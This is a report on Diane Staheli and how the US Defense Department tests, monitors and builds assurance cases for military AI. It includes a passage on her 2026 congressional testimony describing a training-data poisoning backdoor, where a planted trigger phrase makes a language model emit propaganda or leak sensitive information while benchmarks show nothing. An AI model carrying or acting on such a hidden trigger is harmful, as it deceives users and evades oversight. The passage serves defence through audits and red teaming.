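# Diane Staheli on testing, evaluating and assuring military AI

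## Who Diane Staheli is and where her views are recorded

Diane Staheli is a specialist in software engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US Defense Department. In 2022 she became the department's Chief of Responsible AI, and she later worked at the White House before returning to the laboratory. Much of her work is about how a military can know that an AI system is fit for use when the system keeps changing and cannot be tested under every condition.

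Light, weather, altitude, terrain, camera type and camouflage all affect how well a program picks out vehicles in drone footage. Ten factors with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations, but a test team might manage only a few hundred flights. Engineers can often read conventional software's code to work out how it will behave in cases they did not try. They can work out much less this way about a model trained on examples, so a good result in haze is only weak evidence of how it will perform in fog. Earlier results may also no longer apply after the developer retrains the model or the other side repaints its vehicles.

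An adversary can also create the gap on purpose. In *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her written testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Staheli described how an attacker might plant web posts that tie an unusual phrase, such as "symphonic paradox", to a chosen response. If a developer collects the posts as training data, the finished model behaves normally until someone types the phrase, when it might produce propaganda or reveal sensitive information. Its scores on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, might not change. To trigger the behavior, a tester would have to think of typing that phrase. Staheli therefore proposes checking the sources of the training data before testing, and regularly auditing and monitoring what the model does afterward.

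### Career

Staheli holds master's degrees in software engineering from Harvard University and in human factors from Bentley University, according to *Diane Staheli*, a biography from USGIF, a geospatial intelligence association. She worked at a home-networking startup and an information security company. At Lincoln Laboratory, she led research groups serving cyber security, intelligence, joint operations and homeland security. In *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, an interview that her new employer, CDAO, published in December 2022, she recalled that the last group she ran before joining the government studied robustness, resilience, explainability and ethics in AI.

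Her two degrees help explain her interest in evaluation that includes the user. An AI tool can meet its specification, which a software engineer would check, and still fail a human-factors specialist's test of whether a tired analyst will understand its output and know when to doubt it. In the interview, Staheli said she had always been interested in how people interact with technology, and that AI brought new challenges there. She called her move into government "a natural evolution" of her earlier work.

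That employer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department had just assembled from several older bodies. One was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018 to help the armed services adopt AI. Staheli had already worked with its leaders on a study that helped define its first projects. She joined CDAO's AI Assurance Directorate. Assurance is the work of establishing grounds for confidence in a system. Her Responsible AI division was to help steer the policies, practices, standards and metrics by which the department buys and builds trustworthy AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. She succeeded Alka Patel, who had held the equivalent post at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center until she left in October 2021.

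MeriTalk, a government technology news site, says CDAO started operations in February 2022, while ExecutiveBiz, a trade site, gives June, when the office reached full operating capability. Staheli arrived a few weeks before that. ExecutiveBiz still listed her as chief a little over a year later, but by February 2024 the division had an acting chief, Matthew Kuan Johnson. *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews* (Vincent, 2024) includes a photograph of him leading a session that month. So Staheli left the post between the summer of 2023 and February 2024, after well over a year in it.

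She was Assistant Director for AI Applications in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where she worked on AI research for public missions and the management of AI risk. Constellation Research's *Diane Staheli*, a biography from that period, says she had been the first US representative on NATO's Data and AI Review Board. *AI Research and Development Progress Report 2020 2024*, from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists her as a co-chair of an interagency subcommittee on machine learning. The list dates from before January 2025, since it names Arati Prabhakar, who left that month, as the science office's director.

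She also worked for the National Security Council and was a visiting research fellow at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Diane Staheli, MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, the biography for her 2026 testimony, lists both jobs without dates. By the time she testified, she was back at Lincoln Laboratory as a senior member of the technical staff. The biography calls the Defense Department, where she also served, the "Department of War", a name the department has used since 2025.

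### The testing system and the principles she inherited

The Defense Department tested equipment for decades before it bought any AI. Test and evaluation is its formal process for finding out what a system does and judging whether that is good enough. The process has two main parts.

Developmental testing takes place during design and development, to find faults and check that a system meets its specifications. The Department of Defense expects the results to inform decisions about the initial concept, the technology's maturity, design trade-offs, manufacturing and upkeep. For the drone program, a developmental test might measure how many vehicles the model finds in a set of labelled images, and how that number falls as the images get darker.

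In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is effective, suitable and survivable. Roughly, a system is effective if it accomplishes the mission, suitable if a unit can operate and maintain it, and survivable if it keeps working under attack. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the current instruction, requires testers to use a version representative of what units will receive, with trained operators. The conditions must include relevant extremes of environment, the threats the system is likely to meet, and the other systems it has to work with. The drone program would now run on an exercise, with analysts using it to look for camouflaged vehicles while someone jams the data link. Testers would judge whether the analysts find the right vehicles in time,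 which a high score on labelled images does not establish.

CDAO has an advisory role in this arrangement. Under the 2024 instruction, it issues guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI, and it coordinates with the developmental and operational test authorities on shared tools. The instruction describes the system around Staheli's former office, but it took effect in December 2024, after she had left, so it is not evidence of her opinions.

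The department's five ethical principles for AI likewise predate her. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended them in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation, and the department adopted them in February 2020. In the order of the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, and somewhat shortened, they are:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
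- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate one that misbehaves.

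The fourth principle bears most directly on the opening question. It narrows the problem, since testers need only cover the conditions within a stated use. If the drone program is for daylight over open country, nobody has to show that it works at night in a city. But somebody must write that use down precisely and commanders must respect it, which is hard in wartime. The principle also requires testing to continue after the system enters service. The fifth principle provides a fallback for faults that testing missed.

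### The 2022 Pathway

These principles are too general for a programme manager to apply directly. The department calls the work of putting them into practice "Responsible AI", and CDAO's stated aim for that work is "justified confidence", meaning confidence no stronger than the evidence supports. In *Responsible AI*, CDAO's public account of the subject, the phrase appears next to a demand to innovate faster than threats develop. The two aims can conflict because evidence takes time to collect.

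The main plan is the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed and CDAO announced on 22 June 2022. CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) lists the headings for the plan's goals and tasks: governance, "warfighter trust", the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, and the workforce. Testing standards are one part of the plan, along with accountability checks, safety considerations and the design of systems around their human users.

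It seems safest to treat Staheli as the official who brought the Pathway to publication and then had to carry it out, and to attribute its ideas to the department. CDAO credited her with having "spearheaded this important document to publication", and her Constellation Research biography lists its release among her accomplishments. But she had been in the job only weeks when it came out, and it rests on tenets that Hicks had issued in May 2021, a year before Staheli arrived.

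Staheli's own comments on the Pathway, in the December 2022 interview, are about administration. She valued it because it spelled out tasks and assigned responsibility for each. "We felt it was important to be extremely specific," she said of the actions it sets out. Her office's role was to synchronise and coordinate the work.

### The December 2022 interview

Tools take up more of the interview than any other subject. Staheli's first step was to find out what tools the department needed and who needed them, considering programme managers and senior leaders as well as developers. Her team was preparing a framework to separate tools specific to Responsible AI, such as those for reducing bias or explaining a model's output, from those that any good machine-learning team would use, such as automated systems for integrating and releasing new code. The distinction shows where ordinary engineering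 practice is enough and where the department has to find or commission something new. She then hoped to identify candidates for pilot programmes and run experiments to see whether the tools were useful. She wanted a basic working version of the whole suite within a year. Constellation Research lists the launch of the department's Responsible AI Toolkit among her achievements, so at least part of that plan succeeded.

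She said less about assessment. The office was, she said, making good progress "towards being data-driven in our RAI [Responsible AI] assessments of programs", but she did not specify the data or say what finding would count against a programme. The closest thing to a concrete example is an inventory of the department's AI, for which CDAO was collecting data with an existing application named GameChanger. An inventory is a sensible start, since an office can hardly assess programmes it does not know about, but it does not show whether any of them work.

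She was more pointed about measuring her own office. The Pathway called for performance metrics, and Staheli wanted not only to track completed tasks but also to know "if our work is having an impact" and to drive accountability across the department. An office can publish every guide on its list without helping any programme catch a fault earlier. Staheli offered no measure of impact, but she expected a year of data and lessons to give her team something to analyse. She promised the community a progress report the following year.

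Other answers cover a training curriculum, an academic consortium to encourage basic research, and a working council to govern the effort. Staheli says almost nothing about test methods. She does not discuss how to choose test conditions, how many trials are enough, what score should allow a system into service, or when a software change should trigger new testing. The experiments she describes would evaluate tools for building AI responsibly, not military systems that contain AI. She was asked about her background and plans, so the omission does not suggest that she thought testing unimportant. But these answers are the longest public statement of her views from her time as chief, and they cannot support a claim about how she wanted the department to test.

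### Whose words they are

Staheli has signed few public documents, and much of what circulates under her name is institutional writing. The 2026 testimony is the most direct record of her own views. She is its only named author, and she was outside the department when she gave it, although Lincoln Laboratory depends heavily on defence funding. Most of the testimony concerns China's data strategy and the security of openly available models, and only a short passage near the end discusses benchmarks and independent evaluators.

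She also spoke and answered questions at the hearing, and one answer went beyond her prepared text. When the chairman asked the panel about cooperation with allies, Staheli briefly raised, unprompted, what she called an overlooked area, the data needed for testing AI. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), she explains that contractors and startups sometimes struggle to get government mission data for their products, and that the same data is essential for checking that those products are robust, reliable and representative of the missions they serve. She asked for better channels for sharing it. The transcript should be read with some care, because in it she says that poisoned data could "suddenly" manipulate a model's behaviour, while her written testimony has "subtly", which fits the argument much better.

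The 2022 interview is also in her own words, but her employer's public affairs staff published it while she held the post. Officials in that position do not usually say much about what is going badly. In many of her answers she also says "we", speaking for a team.

Two further documents, a 2014 survey and a 2021 response to NIST, are joint work. They are evidence of positions she was willing to sign, but they don't show who drafted a given sentence or who held a given view most strongly.

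A CDAO information sheet from July 2022 needs even more caution. It deals directly with testing and names Staheli as the contact, but she may not have written it. The sheet is good evidence of what her office was telling people at the time, as is the Pathway. News coverage of her appointment adds little about her own views. DefenseScoop quoted a CDAO spokeswoman, Sarah Flaherty, on Staheli's experience, but did not quote Staheli.

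## Testing an AI system from design through use in the field

The most detailed account of testing with Staheli's name on it is *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, from 2021, the year before she joined the Defense Department. NIST had asked for advice on the framework, and Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues replied for Lincoln Laboratory that risk management has to cover a system's whole life, from the first idea to monitoring in use.

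### Before and during design

The nine contributors want planners to decide whether AI suits the job before design begins. That decision depends on whether privacy rules limit the training data, who the system could harm, and what happens when it is wrong, whether by accident or because of an attack. Planners should also consider what happens if users trust the system too much or too little, and decide how to grade the severity of errors. They should then turn their answers into requirements.

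Later testing depends on those requirements. A test team cannot fail a system for being fragile if nobody has specified how robust it must be. In the drone program, missing a missile launcher may matter far more than mistaking a tractor for a truck. If the planners record that, the testers know what to focus on in their few hundred flights.

Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommend that during development, engineers check where the data came from, whether its labels are right and whether it represents the conditions of use. Engineers should also look for overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, and for catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material destroys an older ability. The group also wanted minimum standards for documentation, which can show testers what the training data lacks. For example, a tester who reads that every training image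 was taken in summer knows to request tests with snow.

### Five test methods

Kratkiewicz and colleagues called the AI testing in many academic papers ad hoc and the results hard to compare. They suggested five approaches, describing each in a line or two without worked examples, but the drone program can provide some.

Verification of properties means establishing, often by mathematical proof, that a model behaves as intended. An engineer might prove that no brightness change under 2% in a given image can make the model switch its label from "truck" to "tank". The proof covers every such change, whereas test flights can only sample them. But the method works only for properties that someone can define exactly, so it can't prove that a model recognises camouflaged tanks.

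Metamorphic testing is useful when testers don't know the right answer but know how two answers should relate. For example, a tester can run a model on an aerial photograph whose vehicles no one has counted, then rotate the photograph and run the model again. The count should stay the same, so if it goes from 12 to nine, at least one count is wrong. The method avoids the expense of labeling data. However, a model that misses the same three vehicles both times will pass.

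The other three methods are forms of stress testing. Targeted stress testing covers disturbances that are likely in a particular deployment, such as dust on the lens for a unit going to the desert. Broad stress testing covers common disturbances that could affect almost any deployment, such as noise or missing data, so a tester might delete every tenth video frame. Adaptive stress testing searches for any way to make the system fail. A program varies the haze, altitude and camera angle in a simulator, records where the detector does worse, and tries similar conditions.

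Adaptive testing is useful when there are ten million combinations to test, because it concentrates on those where the system is likely to fail. Because of this focus, it finds failures more often than a unit would meet them in normal use, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in the field.

### When the training data is corrupt

Any of these tests can mislead if someone has tampered with the training data. Kratkiewicz and colleagues compared this to a problem in cybersecurity, where software that flags unusual network traffic works badly if an intruder was already active when engineers recorded normal traffic.

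Staheli returned to the subject on her own in her 2026 testimony, which discussed large language models. Benchmark scores may not reveal the corruption, as with her planted phrase. She says the corrupted documents may be a tiny fraction of the training data, and the model may still perform well on most tasks.

She adds that mislabelled examples and low-quality data can also produce hidden faults, even without an attacker. Many American developers start from the same few collections of web pages, so one corrupted source could affect models that look independent. That weakens the natural check of comparing one model's answers with another's.

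So Staheli proposes adding regular audits to benchmarks, with particular attention to sensitive or high-stakes queries, where a rare fault would do the most harm. She also wants red teaming, in which experts probe a system for failures without being limited to a fixed list of tasks. She suggests that AI agents could do some of the exploring while people interpret what they find. She wants organisations to share and validate reports of attacks and notable failures, as they already do in cybersecurity, so that one group's discovery protects others with the same data or model. These measures improve the odds of finding a fault, but they cannot prove that a model has none, because a red team may look in the wrong place.

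### Deployment and monitoring

Some risks appear only when a system enters service. The 2021 group's list includes reusing a model for a purpose it was not trained for, setting its thresholds badly, and letting its outputs feed back into its inputs. If the drone program's own labels go into the next training set, developers train the new version on the old one's mistakes.

For systems in use, Kratkiewicz and colleagues propose three steps drawn from cybersecurity: detect, respond and recover. To detect problems, operators watch for suspicious inputs, changes in the kind of data the system receives, and falling performance. People also audit some of the system's decisions. Depending on how serious a mistake would be, they might check a random sample, the cases where the model's confidence was low, or every high-stakes decision.

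One change the group mentions is a new camera, and some invented figures show why it matters. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of images from its old camera and on 70% of images from a new one. When the new camera supplies 40% of the images, overall accuracy is:

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85%

Drift is a change in the data, setting or task after training. It can make earlier test results misleading even when nobody has altered the model.

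The single figure of 85% also doesn't show where most of the errors come from. Out of 1,000 images, the old camera's 600 produce 30 errors and the new camera's 400 produce 120, so the new camera accounts for four-fifths of the errors. Earlier in the changeover, when the new camera supplied only a tenth of the images, overall accuracy would have been 92.5%, and a busy team might have attributed the drop to the weather. Measuring accuracy is also slow, because somebody has to establish what was in each picture, whereas the team can see immediately from a log which camera took it. That is a good reason to monitor the inputs as well as the results.

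A response might be to take the system offline, switch to a backup, return to older procedures, or keep using the system with restrictions. In the camera example, the unit could keep using the detector on images from the old camera while analysts check the new camera's images by eye. Recovery is the return to normal operation. The team would label images from the new camera, retrain the model, and test it on both cameras in case retraining had made it worse on the old one.

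Kratkiewicz and colleagues want people to write the response and recovery plans before deployment, so that nobody loses time when something goes wrong. Planning early also forces a programme to check whether its fallback would work. If the fallback is to search footage by hand, for example, analysts who have not done that for a year will be slow at it.

### "Early, often, and always"

In July 2022 Staheli's office made a similar case to the rest of the department. Its information sheet, CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), urges programmes to build in testing and Responsible AI "early, often, and always". They should start early because choices about concept and design affect how well anyone can test the system later. They should test often so that the results feed back into development. They should continue after fielding because nobody can test every operating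 condition, and because many AI systems keep changing, as do their surroundings and uses.

CDAO applies this to non-combat systems as well as weapons. It also warns programmes not to expect a "magic" number for Responsible AI. They will have to combine several kinds of evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use. The sheet has a lot in common with the 2021 response, but many people who test software held these views, so this is weak evidence that Staheli wrote the sheet.

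*DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (GovCIO Media & Research, 2022) reports that Staheli, at a department symposium that year, asked how someone could "take something from concept to solution through this pipeline", applying separate tools along the way, and spoke of "making it easy". She was talking about development in general, but convenience matters in testing too, because a programme manager with a deadline is likely to skip a check if it takes a week to find the right tool.

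The Responsible AI Toolkit was the office's main attempt to lay out such a path. For systems already in use, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* turns the general advice into tasks, including these:

- Check that the task specification still holds, that the inputs are still valid and secure, and that new data does not degrade the system.
- Set up procedures to watch for drift, misuse, new and unintended uses, and the loss of skill among operators.
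- Set up ways to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that misbehaves.
- Plan how to release updates, and whether doing so means risky downtime.
- Keep the data, the model and the users' training up to date.
- Decide in advance what conditions will trigger the system's retirement.
- Record lessons and near misses where other projects can find them.

A team that followed the list would probably catch the camera problem, because the new images would make it question whether the inputs were still valid. But the tasks leave each programme to set the specific numbers. For example, teams should retrain models "frequently enough to remain relevant", which a hurried team can interpret as it likes. Teams also don't have to use the Toolkit, which CDAO introduced as a "voluntary process" and a living document.

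The firmest rule in the monitoring tasks on when a system needs a new review comes from the department's separate policy on autonomous weapons. A weapon needs a new review before development and another before fielding if a change to its algorithm, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures takes it outside what senior officials approved.

### What continuous testing costs

Continuous testing needs data from the field, and Staheli told the 2026 hearing that mission data can be hard to get. She also said, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript of the session, that benchmarks are "very broad, general testing" and that there was not yet a testing regime to show users which metrics their own application must meet. A unit might therefore collect plenty of data after fielding a system and still not know what score it should reach. She added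 that there were no standard places to take a model for testing.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, recommended a repository for data from systems in training and operational use in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). The repository would help with access, but someone would still have to label the data.

Because testers' time is limited, the Defense Science Board would match their role to how quickly a system must adapt. For a program that recognises major combat vehicles, where the targets and sensors change slowly, the board thought existing processes were generally adequate, with testers conducting each evaluation themselves. Systems for countering roadside bombs may need updates within days or hours because the enemy adapts, so the board would automate much of the testing and have a tester review the overall results. Some electronic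 warfare systems would have to adapt faster than a person can react. Engineers would test limits on these systems' inputs and outputs beforehand, and the systems should alert operators when they receive data unlike their training data.

This seems better than retesting everything all the time, but it depends on putting each system in the right group and noticing when it no longer belongs there. The drone program looks like the board's slow case, but a new camera could change that. The board notes that a change of sensor can alter data quality and therefore performance.

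Programmes also have to decide which updates need a retest. The board would separate safety-critical software from the rest, so that programmes can update the rest faster. That works well for conventional code, where an engineer can often show that a change to the map display doesn't affect the weapon controls, but less well inside a trained model, where retraining to fix one fault can change the results on almost anything. A sensible minimum might be to rerun a standard set of automated tests after every retraining, and to test again with users in realistic conditions when the sensor, the task or the enemy's methods change.

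Benchmarking advanced models with a standard set of tests can cost millions of dollars, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that favours more testing. The memo also acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often to re-evaluate a deployed model.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worries about the department "getting bogged down in process", according to *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He would test an AI system for personnel paperwork very differently from a weapon.

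### Is the department ready?

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the same event that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates. He said nobody in the world was better at testing than the Pentagon, as long as development followed a "very linear process". Older command software received an upgrade every couple of years, which left time for several stages of tests. AI updates might come in hours or days, and Shanahan thought that AI without regular updates could become worse than no AI.

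He tentatively suggested qualifying some people to test AI within their own units, so that some wartime updates would not have to go back to a central facility. This would save time, but a unit that badly wants a tool would then have to judge whether the tool is good enough. Central testers could reduce that problem by setting the tests and later checking a sample of the results.

The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that the department's "current rigid approach" of tying tests to programme milestones would not work for AI in a changing environment. The department had already created a faster route for buying software, but in 2024 the board found no weapon programme using it.

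Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes a department instruction that took effect on 8 September. Before deploying an AI capability, the department's components must verify that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and they must then monitor those benchmarks continuously in operation. Software teams that use AI must also record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, which should make it easier to see what has changed when a result gets worse.

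The same department's January 2026 AI strategy makes deployment of the latest models within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. Thirty days may be enough for a programme that already has automated tests and a baseline to compare against, but it is very little time to write the tests, find typical users and arrange an exercise.

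There is less evidence of what programmes do in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the department in mid-2025 about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It is not encouraging that three did not know, though the answers are only statements of intent and GAO says the sample cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

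Staheli's old division has little capacity to help them. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, CDAO officials said the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. But in February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. EconoTimes adds that officials doubted the division would fill the vacancies during a restructuring, and that 29 of the 2022 Pathway's 64 lines of work were unfinished in April.

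Outsiders now find it harder to follow what happens next. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the department has since renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and that in late November 2026 its website's leadership page listed only the head and his deputy.

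## Assurance cases and their place in Defense Department testing

A programme that tests throughout a system's life will collect flight results, data audits, stress tests and monitoring logs. Somebody has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries used the method long before AI, usually calling it a "safety case".

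*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Its main claim for any AI system is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve what its owners intend without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. The paper's seven contributors came from CDAO and two research organisations that work for the government. Staheli had left CDAO by then and was not a contributor.

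### The parts of a case

That claim is too broad to test, so the rest of the case breaks it down. The context specifies which version of the system, which users, and which places and conditions the claim covers. Sub-claims divide the main claim into statements narrow enough to check, and each needs evidence, such as test results, analyses or records. Assumptions are statements the argument depends on but nobody has established, such as that the enemy will not repaint its vehicles. The case should also list defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they were right.

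The drone program can serve as an illustration, with invented details. The main claim is that version 4 of the detector is good enough to help analysts find military vehicles. The context is daylight, open country, the current camera and a trained analyst who checks every detection. One assumption is that the enemy's vehicles look like those in the tests. Part of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
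|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1% of vehicles | 300 independent trials without a miss | The test vehicles stood in the open, but the enemy parks beside hedges |
| Analysts can keep up with the false alarms | An exercise with typical analysts | The exercise had less civilian traffic than a real road |
| Nobody has tampered with the training data | Records of each image's source and an audit of the labels | One supplier kept no records |
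| Analysts stop using the detector when conditions leave its scope | An exercise in which haze builds up | The analysts knew that the haze was coming |

No sub-claim is enough on its own. For example, a detector that marked every patch of ground as a vehicle would pass the first row because it would never miss one, but it would overwhelm the analysts with false alarms.

### What 300 clean trials show

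Suppose that each trial is a separate flight over one vehicle, and that the detector has the same probability p of missing it each time. The chance of 300 flights without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, the team sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%

A detector that missed 1% of vehicles would get through 300 flights without a miss only about 4.9% of the time. So if the detector misses nothing in 300 flights, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of flights without a miss gives the approximate limit, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 flights. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would need roughly 470 flights in total, with no further misses, to get back under 1%.

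The calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. A team with 300 video frames from ten flights may not have 300 independent trials. If the light and the angle barely change during a flight, its frames will tend to succeed or fail together, and the evidence could amount to little more than ten trials. Even with no misses, ten trials only put the miss rate below about 26%.

The result also covers only the conditions in which the team flew. If 250 of the flights were in clear air and 50 in haze, the haze flights alone support a limit of about 6%. The result also covers only version 4, so after the developer retrains the model, the team needs new trials or a separate argument that the old ones still apply, perhaps based on running both versions on the same stored images.

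None of these flights would reveal a planted trigger unless the trigger happened to be in view. More flights of the same kind would not help much, so the assurance case also has to include the records and the audit.

### CDAO's position in 2022

The July 2022 information sheet from Staheli's office applied assurance cases to ethics as well as performance. CDAO wanted programmes to treat Responsible AI "just like performance, reliability, and safety requirements", and it gave testers the job of building part of the case. For instance, the principle that a system must be traceable could become a requirement that an auditor can find out which images went into a given version, and a test team could then fail a system that did not meet it.

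The sheet's warning against expecting a single "magic" number makes sense because, as CDAO also noted, the five ethical principles depend on one another in use and are inseparable from effectiveness, safety and cybersecurity. Averaging scores for the principles would let a detector's excellent accuracy offset the lack of an off switch. An assurance case shows that the switch is missing, but somebody still has to judge whether that matters for the stated use.

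Few people understood both ethics and testing, so CDAO was writing frameworks and tools to help ordinary programme staff draft evaluation plans. This would free the experts to review and improve plans across many programmes.

In the sheet, CDAO quotes only Jane Pinelis, its Chief of AI Assurance. She described the aim as justified confidence that systems meet their requirements and "support missions through ethical action". She said that different stakeholders need different arguments, evidence and levels of assurance. A commander deciding whether to use the drone program tonight might need to know how it performs in haze, while an ally might ask for proof that people can overrule it.

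Pinelis was Staheli's superior. AI Assurance contained both a testing branch and the Responsible AI division, according to *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of slides by the head of the testing branch (Elliott, 2022). One slide summarizes the idea as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". The framework is best attributed to the office and to Pinelis. Staheli is listed on the sheet as the contact, but there is no known signed statement by her on assurance cases, and she did not bring them up in her December 2022 interview with CDAO. She presumably had no strong objection to a method that her own office was promoting, but how she would have used it is unknown.

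### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write assurance cases usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thinks they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. The Nimrod already had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed dangers it should have identified, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe after decades of flying and treated the work largely as paperwork.

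Kapusta and colleagues' proposed process is open to the same objection. The developers themselves set the criteria that others will use to express confidence in the system. They then test the system, improve it and seek approval, and they repeat this until it is approved. The published steps don't include abandoning the programme.

Repeating a test until it passes can also make its statistics misleading. Suppose the detector misses 1% of vehicles, and after each failed series of 300 flights the team makes a small change that does not help. Any one series has about a 4.9% chance of having no misses, but the chance that at least one of five series has none is about 22%. If the assurance case reports only the series with no misses, it cannot validly claim 95% confidence.

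Defenders of assurance cases can reply that these are faults in how people write and review them. Independent reviewers could insist on seeing every series, choose some of the test conditions themselves, check whether the listed defeaters are real, and look for others that the developers left out. A written argument makes such review easier than a folder of test reports does, because a reviewer can point to the step that fails.

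An assurance case can also expose faults that each specialist's review misses. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without either checking whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

I find no requirement for independence in the framework itself, however.

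Kapusta and colleagues call for review by "appropriate stakeholders" and let each organisation decide the roles. The reply therefore depends on whether the department has reviewers with enough independence, time and expertise.

### Who tests, who reports and who decides

CDAO advises on testing and was never meant to be that reviewer for every weapon. The older organisations kept their responsibilities. The developmental test office, which belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, writes guidance for tests during development. The armed services run most of the tests through bodies such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

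The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests of major systems. Congress created it in 1983, and its director needs Senate confirmation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Federal law requires the director to send Congress a summary of each year's operational testing, such as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The director also reports to Congress on individual weapons. In early 2024, the director shared the F-35 fighter's test results with the defence committees, and DOT&E says the results informed the decision on full-rate production.

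The director informs fielding decisions but has no general veto over them. Federal law gives the office some power to delay fielding. The director must approve the operational test plan for a major weapon programme, and the programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on the results. Acquisition officials then make the decision, and they can go ahead despite a bad report. Much AI software is not a major weapon programme, so these legal checks may not apply to it.

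### What the new guidance keeps and adds

CDAO's frameworks fit into this older system. CDAO (2024) published four, covering the model, its human users, its integration with other systems, and operational testing. The operational framework keeps the traditional questions of whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable. The model framework adds checks on data integrity, bias, resilience and drift.

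Elliott's earlier slides show more clearly what would change in practice. He proposed smaller, more frequent operational tests leading up to the main one, each stressing a particular part of the mission. Because testers cannot try everything, he also wanted systems to fail "gracefully". For the drone program, that might mean showing a warning when the image is too poor to read, instead of an empty screen that an analyst could take for an empty field. On his last slide, he asked the audience how their programs tested AI and what metrics they should use, which suggests the subject was still unsettled in 2022.

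By February 2025 the older testing community had taken up much of this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a section on the CDAO frameworks. In it, the department accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output and partly because the systems change quickly. The department wants testers involved from the start of development, when they can still help write requirements that a realistic test programme could check. It also recommends mathematical proof as a supplement to physical tests.

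The guidebook leaves ordinary rule-based programs to existing software testing methods, even when people call them AI. It also leaves fuller coverage of generative AI to later editions. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it is a significant gap now that the department wants to deploy new commercial models within weeks of their release.

The developmental test office distinguishes testing, which is measurement, from evaluation, which is judgement. The Department of Defense says on its website that evaluation remains crucial even where comprehensive testing is unrealistic, and that testers will have to interpret how far results apply beyond the test conditions. An assurance case is one place to record that interpretation. In a 2023 report on testing AI, the National Academies cite the view that the purpose of testing is to produce the evidence that completes an assurance argument.

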